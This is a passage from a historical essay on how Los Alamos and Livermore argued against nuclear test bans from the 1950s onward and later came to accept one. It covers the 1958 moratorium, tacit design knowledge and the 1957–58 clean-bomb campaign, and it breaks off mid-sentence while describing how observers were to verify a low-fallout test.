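# How the US nuclear weapons laboratories resisted test bans and came to accept one

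## The weapons laboratories, nuclear tests and the test-ban treaties

Three government laboratories develop US nuclear warheads. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, and Livermore, in California, design the nuclear parts, and Sandia, with sites in both states, engineers the rest. Until 1992 the laboratories relied on test explosions. In *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025), the Congressional Research Service counts 1,054 American tests in all. From the mid-1950s, governments negotiated test bans, which are agreements to stop such explosions. A partial ban covers some environments, such as the atmosphere, and a comprehensive ban covers all of them.

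For about four decades, the directors and leading scientists of Los Alamos and Livermore argued against test bans, especially comprehensive ones. In *The Test Ban Challenge*, a collection of declassified documents, Burr (2010) counts the laboratories and the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services) among the internal opponents who helped stop President Carter's attempt at a comprehensive ban in the late 1970s. Officials now cite the laboratories as evidence that the country can do without tests, as Energy Secretary Chris Wright did in May 2026 at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Energy* (2026).

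The usual explanation is that the laboratories accepted a ban in the 1990s in exchange for a formal voice on any return to testing and Stockpile Stewardship, a large program that maintains warheads by inspection, experiment and simulation. How much this bargain explains is disputed, because there is disagreement over what the laboratories learned from tests and what they lost under each agreement.

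### Who runs the laboratories, and why two of them design warheads

The federal government owns all three sites, and contractors run them. A consortium of Battelle, Texas A&M University and the University of California runs Los Alamos. Another consortium, which includes Bechtel and the University of California, runs Livermore, and a Honeywell subsidiary runs Sandia. During the decades of argument over test bans, the University of California alone managed both design laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore.

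The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency that Congress set up inside the Department of Energy in 2000, sponsors the laboratories. Earlier sponsors were the Atomic Energy Commission (1946 to 1974), then briefly the Energy Research and Development Administration, and from 1977 the Department of Energy. Congress sets the budget each year. For fiscal year 2025 it gave NNSA $19.3 billion for work on warheads, which also pays for four production plants and the former test site in Nevada.

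The Congressional Research Service puts the permanent staff at about 8,600 for Livermore, 12,800 for Los Alamos and 14,200 for Sandia. NNSA's federal workforce is around 2,000. So the government relies on the laboratories both for its warheads and for judging whether they work. It can get a second opinion from reviewers such as JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with security clearances, but they depend heavily on data from the laboratories.

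Los Alamos opened in 1943 and built the first atomic bombs. By 1951 Edward Teller, a physicist who had long pressed for a hydrogen bomb, was complaining that Los Alamos moved too slowly on it. He and Ernest Lawrence, who headed the University of California's Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, campaigned for a second design laboratory, and the Atomic Energy Commission opened one at Livermore in 1952. The sponsors kept both because they wanted competition for new designs and a second team able to criticize the first. The two laboratories still split the work, with Los Alamos leading on the B61 bomb and the W76 and W88 submarine missile warheads, and Livermore on the new versions of the W80, for cruise missiles, and the W87, for land-based missiles.

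Sandia, which dates from 1949, has less at stake in a test ban. It makes products such as power sources and the devices that arm and fire a weapon, and it can bench-test most of these as often as needed without a nuclear explosion. The dispute over test bans was therefore mostly with Los Alamos and Livermore.

### How a two-stage warhead works

Plutonium and some forms of uranium are fissile, which means that a neutron can split the nucleus of an atom, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons. The average number of those neutrons that go on to split another nucleus is called k. After n rounds, one fission has led to about kⁿ. The reaction dies out if k is below 1, when the material is subcritical, and grows without outside help if k is above 1, when the material is supercritical. With k equal to 2, about eighty rounds are enough to split every atom in a kilogram of plutonium, and they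 take roughly a microsecond. Compressing the metal raises k because neutrons are then less likely to escape before they hit a nucleus.

Most of a warhead's design serves to get k, the neutron multiplication factor, well above 1 and keep it there until the device blows itself apart.

1. Chemical explosives surround the pit, a hollow plutonium shell. They detonate together and drive the pit inward.
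2. The compressed plutonium becomes supercritical and a chain reaction runs through it.
3. The heat starts fusion in a little deuterium and tritium gas (heavy forms of hydrogen) inside the pit. This fusion adds little energy of its own, but it floods the plutonium with neutrons, so that far more of the plutonium splits. Designers call this step boosting.
4. X-rays from this first stage, the primary, fill the warhead's case and compress the second stage, the secondary.
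5. The secondary, which contains fusion fuel and usually uranium, releases most of the warhead's energy.

Each step depends on the one before it. If boosting falls short, the primary may release too little energy to set off the secondary, and the warhead then produces a small fraction of its intended yield. Arguments over whether warheads stay reliable without tests have therefore mostly been about primaries.

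### What a test explosion measures

The yield, or size, of a nuclear explosion is usually given in kilotons, each equal to the energy of a thousand tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb's yield was about 15 kilotons. In the later decades, American tests typically took place underground. Crews lowered the device and a canister of instruments into a deep shaft, sealed it and fired. The instruments had a tiny fraction of a second to send their readings up the cables before the explosion destroyed them. Burr describes an extreme case, the Cannikin test of November 1971 on Amchitka Island in Alaska, which tested the warhead for the Spartan anti-missile missile. At just under five megatons, or 5,000 kilotons, it was the largest underground test the United States ever conducted. About 38 hours later, the ground above it began to sink, forming a crater a mile and a half wide.

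The simplest result was total yield, which scientists worked out from the speed of the shock wave in the rock and from radioactive debris drilled out afterwards. Other instruments recorded how quickly the chain reaction grew and how much radiation each stage gave off. From these measurements, the designers could tell whether the primary had boosted and whether the secondary had responded as expected.

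The designers then compared all this with their calculations, which in the early years could be badly wrong. They predicted 9.5 megatons for the Yankee shot in the Pacific in May 1954 and got 13.5. Predictions have improved greatly since. In *The Nuclear Testing Moratorium Passes a Milestone*, the Union of Concerned Scientists argues that advanced nuclear states no longer need to ask whether their weapons will explode, and that the remaining uncertainty is about small departures from the intended yield. The group campaigns for arms control and opposes a return to testing, so it has a stake in this claim, though the claim is consistent with the large number of tests already on record.

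A test explosion was a poor way to measure reliability in the statistical sense. If a laboratory fires one warhead from the stockpile and it works, the true success rate could still be anywhere above 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show by explosions alone that a warhead type works at least 95% of the time, the laboratory would need 59 successes in a row, and no country tested a single type on that scale. A test could show that a design worked at all and that the calculations behind it were sound. It could also reveal a flaw that nobody had thought to calculate, which is much harder to do without testing.

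### Experiments that stop short of a full explosion

Laboratories can use chemical explosives on plutonium without letting the device reach its full yield. These experiments differ in how far the chain reaction goes, and under the US interpretation, that determines which ones the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 (CTBT) permits.

| Experiment | Chain reaction | Nuclear energy released | Under the US reading of the CTBT |
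|---|---|---|---|
| Full-yield test | Runs through the primary and the secondary | The warhead's intended yield | Illegal |
| Hydronuclear experiment | Just becomes self-sustaining, then stops | Tiny, a few pounds of TNT at most | Illegal |
| Subcritical experiment | Never becomes self-sustaining | Almost none | Legal |

In a hydronuclear experiment, the laboratory uses the weapon's design but so little fissile material that the reaction barely starts. The chemical explosives release far more energy than the nuclei do. The experiment gives information about the first moments of supercriticality, and particularly about safety, such as whether an accidental detonation at one point of the explosive would produce a nuclear yield. It gives no information about boosting, which needs a much larger reaction. A subcritical experiment stops even earlier and shows how plutonium moves and deforms under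 shock. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States has carried out 34 subcritical experiments in Nevada since it stopped explosive testing. In 2023, NNSA planned to reach about three a year by the end of the decade.

The CTBT prohibits nuclear explosions but does not define them. The United States reads it as a zero-yield treaty. A Congressional Research Service brief (2025) quotes the State Department's wording, which rules out "any test that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction of any kind". Under this reading, the limit is k equal to 1, regardless of yield. France and Britain take the same view, while other governments may read their obligations more narrowly. The laboratories cared a good deal about where the limit was set, because even a limit of a few kilotons would have let them keep studying primaries.

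### The agreements, 1958 to 1996

Two worries drove the negotiations, radioactive fallout and the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. Fallout from tests in the open air alarmed the public around the world, especially after an American test in 1954 contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In a 1962 memorandum summarized by Burr, Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, argued that a comprehensive ban would slow the spread of weapons because a country could build and stockpile them without testing but could not be "sure" of them. The laboratories also expected to become less sure of their own weapons without testing, though after hundreds of tests they were in a far better position than a newcomer.

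The first halt to testing was a moratorium without a treaty. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces it from 22 August 1958, when President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries hurried through a last round of tests that autumn, and talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on 31 October. The moratorium lasted until 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. The United States followed within weeks, and the two countries together fired more than 200 devices in 1961 and 1962.

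On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial test ban in Moscow. It prohibited tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground, because the parties could not agree on inspections. Testing moved underground. Senator Jacky Rosen of Nevada told the Senate Armed Services Committee that her state was the site of 100 atmospheric tests and 828 underground ones between 1951 and 1992.

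A limit on the size of underground tests came next. The US arms control agency had suggested one in the mid-1960s, but the Atomic Energy Commission opposed it, arguing that it would hamper the underground program. In 1974 President Nixon wanted something to sign at his Moscow summit, and the two sides quickly negotiated a treaty with a ceiling of 150 kilotons, ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990, though both governments said in 1976 that they would keep to the limit. The ceiling ended the largest tests but left most of the laboratories' program intact, because 150 kilotons was enough to test a primary at full yield and many complete warheads.

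Carter's attempt at a comprehensive ban failed, and the United States continued testing until its last nuclear explosion on 23 September 1992. A moratorium began that year and has held since. President Clinton signed the CTBT in September 1996. The treaty has not entered into force because several of the 44 countries that must ratify it first, including the United States, have not done so.

### Why the Senate listens to the laboratories

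A President can decide to start or end a moratorium, within any limits Congress has set by law, but the Constitution requires a treaty to have the consent of two thirds of the senators present. If all 100 are present, 34 can block it. A President therefore almost always needs votes from the other party. The senators whose votes are in doubt are seldom physicists, so they want to hear from people who know whether the weapons will still work and whether the other side could cheat.

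Very few people can answer those questions from experience, whether about reliability or cheating, and most of them work for the laboratories or the armed forces. "It takes a weapons program to find a weapons program," the head of NNSA, Brandon Williams, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2026, explaining why his agency builds the sensors that look for foreign tests. Burr and Montford judge that the Joint Chiefs could have doomed the partial ban in 1963 by testifying against it. The Chiefs approved it on conditions, which the White House met.

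Expert witnesses do not decide every vote, however. The Senate rejected the CTBT in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Burr puts much of the blame on conservative Republicans who forced an early vote before the administration had made a serious case. He also calls the laboratories' support "lukewarm". Testimony probably matters most to a minority of undecided senators, but that minority can decide the outcome because a treaty needs a two-thirds majority.

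### Opposing, accepting and being paid to accept

A laboratory opposes a ban when its director or senior scientists, in their official roles, advise the President or Congress not to conclude or ratify it. Asking for an exemption large enough to let weapons tests continue also counts, since a ban with that exemption is a different agreement. A retired scientist who attacks a treaty speaks for himself. Teller is an awkward case because he campaigned against bans for decades after he stepped down as director of Livermore, and many people took his views for the laboratory's.

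The clearest sign that a laboratory has accepted a test ban is a director who states on the record that the country can keep its warheads safe and reliable under the ban, and who then does not ask for tests when a problem turns up. Silence about a ban is not enough to show acceptance. Weaker forms of acceptance are common. The laboratories depend on an agency that answers to the President, so a director may go along with a ban because the President has already chosen it, while privately thinking it a mistake.

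Payment is the hardest of these to establish, because the laboratories depend on public money whether or not there is a ban. It requires showing that the laboratories received money or authority they would not otherwise have got, that this was tied to their consent by an explicit condition or at least a shared understanding, and that their advice was different as a result. A larger budget after 1992 is not enough by itself, since maintaining warheads without tests would have cost money even if the directors had never opposed a ban. A change of mind is not enough either, since new evidence could also have caused it. Testimony in which a director makes support depend on funding is much stronger evidence, and so is a record of officials offering funds to win that support.

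It also matters who benefits from a condition for supporting a treaty. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs asked for, among other things, better equipment for detecting Soviet tests, which addressed a weakness in the treaty. Money for a witness's own laboratory may also address a weakness, if the laboratory needs it to keep warheads working, but the witness has an interest in saying that it does.

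## What a test ban threatened at Los Alamos and Livermore

A test ban would have cost Los Alamos and Livermore some money, but the bigger threat was to their weapons designers, who learned their trade and made their reputations through test explosions. In 1958, while President Eisenhower was considering a halt to testing, officials and laboratory staff wrote a good deal about this threat in private. They could then see whether they had been right during the moratorium that began that autumn.

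### Money, recruits and rivalry

In May 1958 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then funded the laboratories, had $45 million in its base budget for weapons tests, and one official doubted that this would be enough. A ban would have ended most of that spending. The figure comes from *LASL Monthly Program Reports*, a researcher's notes on the Commission's minutes and letters (LASL was the Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory).

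But the laboratories also received a growing amount of money for developing warheads. In March 1958 General Alfred Starbird, who ran the Commission's weapons division, recommended an extra $4.8 million for them. Los Alamos was to spend most of its $2.7 million on the warhead for Nike-Zeus, an anti-missile missile, and Livermore's $2.1 million was for the Polaris submarine missile and small weapons. Two weeks later Edward Teller, who had just become Livermore's director, told the Commission that the laboratory had far more useful work than it could do at its size. Their budgets were therefore fairly safe from a test ban for a few years. After that, a ban would have hurt them, because the armed services wanted lighter warheads that the laboratories did not think they could perfect without tests.

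Recruitment was more vulnerable to a test ban. Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who lived among Livermore's staff in the late 1980s, told MIT News that strong funding and relative freedom in research drew scientists there. Many did not want to spend their careers writing grant proposals and competing for tenure at a university, or to accept industry's limits on their research. Under a ban, a weapons laboratory could still have offered them money and large machines, but it would have lost the nuclear tests that no other employer could provide.

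Rivalry between the two laboratories also pushed up the demand for tests. In July 1958 Starbird was projecting about 18 tests in Nevada for the following year. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, told seven of his senior scientists that he expected Livermore to divide the number by two and decide that nine was too few. He asked them, "Do we keep up with the Joneses?" He thought nine was probably too many for Los Alamos, though he had not told Starbird so.

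Bradbury had been uneasy for months. In January he had written to Starbird that Los Alamos risked becoming a factory for weapon designs, and that he worried it might look less "enthusiastic" than Livermore. He wrote that a moratorium "followed by the possibility of further testing" would at least force the laboratory to take stock, and that the thought of one was "not too painful". His view differed sharply from the public case against a ban, though he was discussing only a halt that might end.

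Livermore was the younger laboratory and had more to prove. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) recounts how its first two tests, in the spring of 1953, fizzled. The first left the tower that had held the device standing, and Los Alamos photographers took pictures of it before Livermore's staff could pull it down with a jeep. Livermore's first hydrogen bomb test, in 1954, gave less than a tenth of the expected yield. Its first success came in March 1955, only three years before a halt to testing became a serious prospect.

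### Tests as a measure of people

Gusterson gives the fullest account of what tests meant to the designers. He arrived in Livermore in 1987 as a graduate student. He told Helen Caldicott, an anti-nuclear campaigner, that he lived in three different houses with laboratory employees, went to different churches on Sundays and joined the laboratory's singles' group and its basketball and baseball teams. According to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997), he had started out as a peace activist and became curious about the scientists after finding he liked one he had debated.

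He came to see tests, rather than weapons, as Livermore's main product, since other plants made the weapons once a round of tests had settled the design. In an essay for the Institute for Advanced Study, *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?*, he adds that newcomers served their apprenticeship through testing, and that "people were tested as much as weapons".

Colleagues ranked designers roughly by how their proposals and tests turned out. In *Designed for death*, Gusterson told Caldicott that designers "really lived for" making a weapon smaller and lighter or getting more yield from it. A designer presented a proposed device to senior colleagues, who criticized it, and competed for a place on the test schedule. One designer told Gusterson that perhaps one proposal in twenty got that far, and that he had seen men in tears over how theirs were received. If the device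 was fired, everybody with access could compare the result with the prediction. Under a ban, a young designer could still propose ideas and defend his calculations, but his colleagues could not judge him by a test.

This evidence has limits. Gusterson studied one laboratory, at a time when protesters were at its gates and its managers were fighting a test ban in Washington. He also started out hostile, although he tried to correct for it. Danny Reviews' *Nuclear Rites*, a review of his book, notes that it ends with fourteen pages of comments by nine of the people he wrote about. More importantly, living in Livermore let him show that tests ranked and trained people, which gave the staff a reason to want them, but it could not show whether the warheads needed them as well, which is a question for physicists.

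### The Bethe panel's prediction

Thirty years earlier, a government panel had considered what a ban would do to the laboratories. In January 1958 the National Security Council, the President's committee on defense and foreign policy, asked for a study of whether a halt to testing could work. Hans Bethe, a Cornell physicist who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos during the war, chaired a group of ten. Harold Brown came from Livermore, and Carson Mark and Roderick Spence came from Los Alamos. The others represented the Air Force, the Defense Department, the CIA and the Atomic Energy Commission, which sent Starbird.

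The National Security Council report of 27 March is mostly about detecting Soviet tests, but it also covers what the United States would lose from a halt. The panel expected that by the end of 1958 the country would have tested warhead designs from 100 to 20,000 pounds. The heavy designs were close to the best practically achievable yield, while the light ones had "far to go". Light two-stage warheads for Polaris and later missiles would need more tests to reach their potential, as would cheap, small battlefield weapons. The panel's members could not agree on whether a halt would leave the United States better or worse off overall.

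They were more definite about the laboratories. The effect of a halt would depend on its terms, its length, the political climate and, in particular, whether the staff believed it was permanent. If the agreement provided for tests to resume automatically should disarmament talks make no progress, staff would expect to test again and could do considerable work in the meantime, building up a backlog of ideas and untested designs. If staff believed the halt was permanent, the weapons groups "would certainly deteriorate rapidly".

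The people who made this judgment had never seen a long halt in testing. The three laboratory members knew the weapons groups better than almost anyone else, but they also belonged to the organizations that a permanent ban would shrink. But the panel did not simply argue the laboratories' case, since it conceded that a temporary halt would do limited damage and declined to call even a permanent one a net military loss.

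If the panel was right, officials could protect the laboratories by managing what the staff believed. Willard Libby, a chemist and the acting chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, came close to proposing this in July 1958, in a letter to both directors about what they should do in a halt. He called the laboratories valuable national assets and suggested that staff could spend 18 months to two years digesting the results of the last two test series. He also advised the directors to plan how to reorganize the work and move people to other jobs, and to keep the plans secret so that nobody in the laboratories would think a halt was imminent.

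### The moratorium, 1958 to 1961

The approaching halt first led to a rush of tests. In June 1958 the Commission wanted to add shots to Hardtack, the series then under way in the Pacific. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, thought the series might be the last and that the laboratories should fire whatever they considered important, regardless of the total. Libby refused to go on record as approving the additions. He said the laboratories had not yet analyzed some of their earlier test data, which might be one reason some Hardtack results were disappointing. If he was right, a pause had some technical value, as Bradbury had also suggested.

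The testing moratorium began at the end of October 1958. Livermore's weapons staff were still busy in 1959, mostly turning designs they had already tested into warheads that a missile could carry. In a July 1959 review, Teller told Starbird that the moratorium was the most important factor in the laboratory's program. He said it left his staff uncertain and, together with the heavy load of warhead orders, held back work on advanced designs. Teller also thought the moratorium might be temporary. Livermore's planners assumed that small underground tests would resume around the start of 1960, and they wanted more people, including about 80 to work on radiation weapons, which would kill mainly by radiation instead of blast. Teller might have made similar complaints if his staff had been drifting away, but Livermore would then hardly have been planning new types of weapon for 1964.

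Los Alamos kept experimenting during the testing halt. Libby had written in July 1958 that work during a halt would probably include experiments "at sub nuclear yields". Such experiments could be used to check that warheads were safe against accidental detonation. Some earlier safety tests had produced larger nuclear yields than expected. Residents as far away as Los Angeles had asked about the fallout, and Hollywood had complained about spoiled film. From early 1960 until tests resumed, Los Alamos ran about 35 hydronuclear experiments. They revealed safety problems in some warheads of the time, but the designers could not make all the necessary changes until full tests were possible again.

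These experiments show that scientists could find an important class of flaw with almost no nuclear yield, which weakens the claim that full tests were necessary. They also show that the laboratories had real technical reasons for wanting to test, because proving that a repaired warhead still worked was harder than finding the flaw.

The United States fired its first underground test in Nevada two weeks after the Soviet Union broke the moratorium. The halt had set back the larger, more elaborate open-air series in the Pacific further, and that series began in April 1962. In July 1958, an Air Force commander had proposed keeping about 390 people in his unit so that Pacific tests could resume within six months. The actual delay was nearly eight months.

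All of this fits the panel's prediction for a halt that staff believe is temporary. It is very little evidence about a permanent halt, because almost nobody at the laboratories had to believe that the 1958–1961 moratorium would be permanent. Eisenhower announced in December 1959 that the country was free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. Figures on how many experienced designers left in those years, and whether they gave the moratorium as the reason, would be better evidence than directors' letters, since directors had reasons to stress the damage when they asked Washington for money.

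Staff did not have to treat a halt in testing as lasting until after 1992. Gusterson (2005) describes designers who stayed, regrouped around computer simulation and tried to train successors who would never see a test. The scale of their problems had changed so much that even a new epoxy in an aging weapon could alarm a design team. This partly supports the "deteriorate rapidly" claim, since the old craft shrank but the laboratories survived on other work.

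### Design knowledge that fades without practice

The Bethe panel did not explain why a design group would decay while it still had its files and computers. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the University of Edinburgh sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that weapons design depends partly on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people cannot fully put into words or equations, such as riding a bicycle. People pass on such skill by working together. If nobody designs weapons for long enough, perhaps two generations, the skill disappears, and a later team with all the drawings would still have to reinvent part of the job.

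They based this on the history of the bomb programs and on interviews with nearly fifty current or retired members of the weapons laboratories. The interviews covered only unclassified matters, so they could ask designers how they worked but could not check the answers against particular weapons. The details come from the version of the article that MacKenzie reprinted.

Designers relied on computer models of up to a million lines of code. The physics behind the models was mostly well established, but the models were approximations, especially for boosting. Before using a new model, designers checked it against the results of earlier tests and adjusted it to fit. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if the measured yield came within 25% of it. Deciding which parts of a model to trust took judgment, which newcomers acquired from older colleagues and from seeing their own predictions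 fail. One interviewee thought a new designer needed five years to become useful, and another thought full training could take ten. A third had tried to write a classified textbook of weapons design and had given up.

Very few people were good at designing nuclear weapons. One interviewee estimated that the country had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976, and another estimated about seventy at the two laboratories together. Losing a few dozen of them could therefore have done more harm than a large budget cut.

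MacKenzie and Spinardi raise some of the objections to the claim that designers' skill could not survive without tests. Part of the testimony for it came from designers who were fighting a test ban at the time and had an obvious motive for making that claim. The interviewees had also spent their careers on weapons whose primaries had very small margins, and simpler, heavier designs are more forgiving. Other countries' first tests all seem to have worked, which is surprising if the essential knowledge existed only in the heads of a few Americans. MacKenzie and Spinardi answer that the Soviet and British programs, which both began by trying to copy an American bomb, had to rediscover much of that knowledge for themselves.

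Livermore's own Nth Country Experiment, described in Nautilus, also counts against the theory. In the 1960s the laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons to design a bomb from unclassified sources, and they succeeded. They designed only a fission bomb, though, and only on paper. The experiment shows that the basic idea is easy to recover, but not whether newcomers could design a light, boosted, two-stage warhead.

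The theory therefore gives good grounds for the laboratories' fear that skill in designing advanced weapons would fade over decades, but much weaker grounds for their fear that existing warheads would soon stop working. The 1958 moratorium was too short to test either claim, since it lasted less than three years and training one designer could take longer. Some people would also welcome the loss of design skill. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as part of what would make disarmament hard to reverse.

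### Interest and sincere belief

The laboratories had an interest in testing, and their leaders said the country needed it. Someone who has spent ten years learning from tests has good reasons to trust them and a lot to lose if they stop. Spinardi (1998), in *Nuclear Weapons Experts*, observes that disagreements about weapons expertise correspond to social interests. That is a reason to be cautious about expert testimony, but it does not show that the experts were insincere or wrong.

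Private letters, whose writers had less need to impress the public, offer some evidence that the technical case for testing was more than a cover for institutional interest. Bradbury's letters contain some discussion of budgets and status, but he also told colleagues that nine tests a year were probably too many for his laboratory. In July 1958 Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos scientist who later became its director, told an Air Force advisory panel that the gains in yield for a given weight were "quite trivial" beside what better accuracy could bring, which a lobbyist for testing would not have said. By the usual rule, halving a missile's average miss distance does as much against a hardened target as an eightfold increase in yield. In the same comments Agnew said he would never recommend an "improved" but untested design for a weapon that mattered. He seems to have believed that new designs needed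 tests, but that the country could often manage without new designs.

Ray Kidder, a veteran Livermore designer, told Congress in the 1980s that experienced designers could keep the stockpile reliable without tests by remanufacturing old weapons. He was the only public dissenter inside the laboratory, according to Gusterson's essay for the Institute for Advanced Study. His colleagues' silence is hard to interpret, because employees of a weapons program do not speak freely about policy. Libby complained in 1958 that the political dispute was holding back Commission employees, meaning those who would have defended testing.

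Gusterson also told MIT News that the test ban debate split Livermore by generation, and that the older scientists still felt that bombs had to be tested by exploding them. Sincere belief or self-interest could equally explain their view, since they had seen more tests give unexpected results and a ban would devalue the skill they had spent their lives acquiring.

The best evidence of whether a director opposed a test ban out of interest or belief would come from a case in which only one thing changed. Withdrawing his objections after receiving money but no new technical results would point to interest, and withdrawing them after new results but no money would point to belief. In the 1990s the laboratories received a great deal of money and many new results within a few years, which is a large part of why their change of position still has rival explanations.

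## Clean bombs and hidden tests: the case against a ban, 1957 to 1960

The harm a test ban would do to the laboratories was a poor argument to put to the public, so between 1957 and 1960 Teller and his allies relied mainly on two others. The first was that a few more years of tests would produce "clean" hydrogen bombs, which would get most of their energy from fusion and leave little fallout. The second was that the Soviet Union could hide underground tests, and so gain from a ban that the United States obeyed. The clean-bomb argument impressed President Eisenhower in 1957 but had lost most of its force by the end of 1958, while people still argue about hidden tests.

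### The White House meeting of June 1957

Fallout became an election issue in 1956. Hewlett and Holl's *A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission* describes how Thomas Murray, one of the five commissioners, urged Congress that February to end American tests of large hydrogen bombs, whatever the Soviet Union did. Adlai Stevenson, a presidential candidate, took up the idea in April. In June the National Academy of Sciences estimated that tests, if they continued at the same rate, would give the average person about 0.1 roentgen over thirty years, compared with 4.3 from natural sources and about 3 from medical X-rays. Most experts thought that even the lowest dose could do some genetic damage, so a tiny risk to each person could still mean many victims worldwide.

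By the spring of 1957 American and Soviet negotiators in London were discussing a temporary halt to testing. On 29 May the Atomic Energy Commission (1957) announced that its laboratories were developing weapons with much less fallout and that these would enter the stockpile.

Ernest Lawrence, Teller and Mark Mills, who headed Livermore's theoretical division, took this case to Eisenhower on 24 June. Strauss, the Commission's chairman, brought them in, and Time reported that they had 45 minutes with the president. *Test Ban* (1957), a newsletter from the Federation of American Scientists, which favored a ban, summarizes their claims. They said the United States already knew how to make a hydrogen bomb with 95% less fallout, and that further development would make the remaining fallout "essentially negligible". They strongly implied that this would take four or five more years of tests.

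Two days later Eisenhower told reporters to expect "an absolutely clean bomb" within the next few years. Teller and Lawrence had told the press about weapons that were 96% pure straight after their visit, according to the historian Gregg Herken's *Notes for Chapter Nineteen* of Brotherhood of the Bomb. In *The President's News Conference* of 3 July, Eisenhower (1957) invited any country that doubted the claim to send instruments to the next American test and measure the fallout.

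Despite the visit, Eisenhower told the same news conference that his offer to suspend tests stood, provided that the suspension came with inspection and a later end to the production of bomb material. He thought the political benefits so great that the country should go ahead "even if you suffered some scientific disadvantage". John Foster Dulles, his Secretary of State, had heard about the scientists' appeal and urged him in writing not to change course. Lawrence, Teller and Mills had nevertheless given opponents of a ban a humanitarian reason for testing, which they had previously lacked.

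Eisenhower also wanted to share the technology with the Soviet Union. On 3 July he said that the scientists had agreed with him. Herken found that after leaving the Oval Office, Teller had asked General Andrew Goodpaster, the President's staff secretary, to pass on the message that sharing would be a bad idea.

Some scientists at Los Alamos objected in public. The local chapter of the Federation of American Scientists, which had over fifty members, sent Eisenhower a statement in July. Its members regretted that people could read the three men's views as an attack on the American proposals in London. They wrote that developing cleaner bombs made sense if nuclear war was coming, but that the more important choice was whether there would be such a war at all.

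### What a clean bomb could do

Most of the dangerous fallout from a hydrogen bomb comes from fission, because a split uranium or plutonium nucleus leaves radioactive fragments. Fusion leaves mostly helium and neutrons. Designers of ordinary 1950s hydrogen bombs surrounded the fusion fuel with uranium. Fast neutrons from the fusion split this uranium, and its fission often supplied half the yield or more. Designers could make a cleaner bomb by replacing the uranium with a heavy metal that does not split, such as lead, but they lost that part of the yield and saved almost no weight.

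Herbert York, Livermore's director until early 1958, calculated that a clean bomb would weigh three to five times as much as a standard one. Livermore's Zuni design weighed six tons and Los Alamos's Navaho more than eight. Neither would have fit on the missiles the armed services were planning. Bradbury warned the Commission that cleaner bombs would inevitably have lower yields, and Brotherhood of the Bomb records that Strauss ignored him.

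Small bombs were harder to make clean than large ones. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Demonstration Shot for Operation Hardtack* (1957) reproduces a September 1957 telegram from Darol Froman, of the Los Alamos director's office. He expected large devices to be cleaner, and feared that a relatively small one might burn badly and get a large share of its energy from fission. A 10-kiloton fission primary supplies 1% of the yield of a one-megaton bomb, but half the yield of a 20-kiloton bomb. Clean designs were therefore least practical for battlefield weapons, which armies would have used close to their own troops and to allied towns.

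Escaping neutrons were a further problem because they make the surrounding soil, air and water radioactive. One Livermore designer told Herken that they would "activate everything in sight". Designers could add a form of boron to absorb the neutrons, but the Livermore designer said this left you "back where you started from". They first had to slow the neutrons with a material rich in hydrogen, such as polyethylene, and the explosion turned some of the polyethylene's carbon radioactive.

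Later designers made large bombs much cleaner. The Soviet Union's biggest test, in October 1961, released about 50 megatons, roughly 97% of it from fusion. A year later Livermore tested a device of about eight megatons that reportedly got more than 99% of its energy from fusion. Lawrence, Teller and Mills had therefore been broadly right about what more tests could achieve at high yields. But "clean" was still a relative term, since the Soviet bomb's fission yield alone was about 1.5 megatons, a hundred times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The American armed services never adopted the Livermore design.

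Livermore's most urgent project at the time was a dirty bomb by this standard. For the Polaris missile, its designers surrounded the fusion fuel with enriched uranium, which promised twice the yield of existing bombs of the same weight. Herken notes that this produced a mostly fission weapon with dramatically more fallout. In the spring of 1958 Teller feared that Eisenhower would cancel the Hardtack series in the Pacific before Livermore could test the Polaris warhead. Mills had just died in a helicopter accident there, and Teller asked Mills's widow to write to Eisenhower urging him to complete the tests. The Polaris tests took place that July, and Teller was delighted with the results.

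### The campaign of 1958 and the Pinon shot

The public campaign for clean bombs peaked early in 1958. On 10 February *Life* magazine published "The Compelling Need for Nuclear Tests" by Teller and Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation who advised Livermore. Their book, *Our Nuclear Future*, came out the same year.

Four days after the article appeared, the White House aide Dearborn (1958) called it a brilliant presentation of the case in his *Memorandum to the President*. He suggested that Eisenhower tell the United Nations that the United States would make and use only clean weapons as soon as testing allowed, and would share the principles with the Soviet Union. He hoped this would turn world opinion, so that the Soviet Union looked like the country willing to leave humanity at risk.

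He attached a longer paper by Captain John Morse of the Commission's staff. Morse conceded that the stockpile contained no clean weapons, that clean weapons weighed more than ordinary ones, and that the military showed little interest in them. He expected further tests to reduce the weight. He also saw a military advantage in clean weapons, since the United States could use them in a limited war with less fear of the consequences, though many opponents of testing would have seen that as a reason not to build them.

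Morse also listed the justifications officials were then giving for tests and the damaging replies they provoked. One justification was "We test to retain laboratories and scientists." Opponents answered that all nuclear weapons were immoral and that both testing and development should stop. So officials did sometimes argue openly that tests kept the laboratories going, and Morse evidently thought this argument was bad publicity.

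Eisenhower's invitation to foreign observers meanwhile had to become an actual test. In September 1957 the Commission and the Defense Department promised that observers chosen through the United Nations could watch one low-fallout shot during Hardtack. The Commission's staff then worked out how the observers could check the claim:

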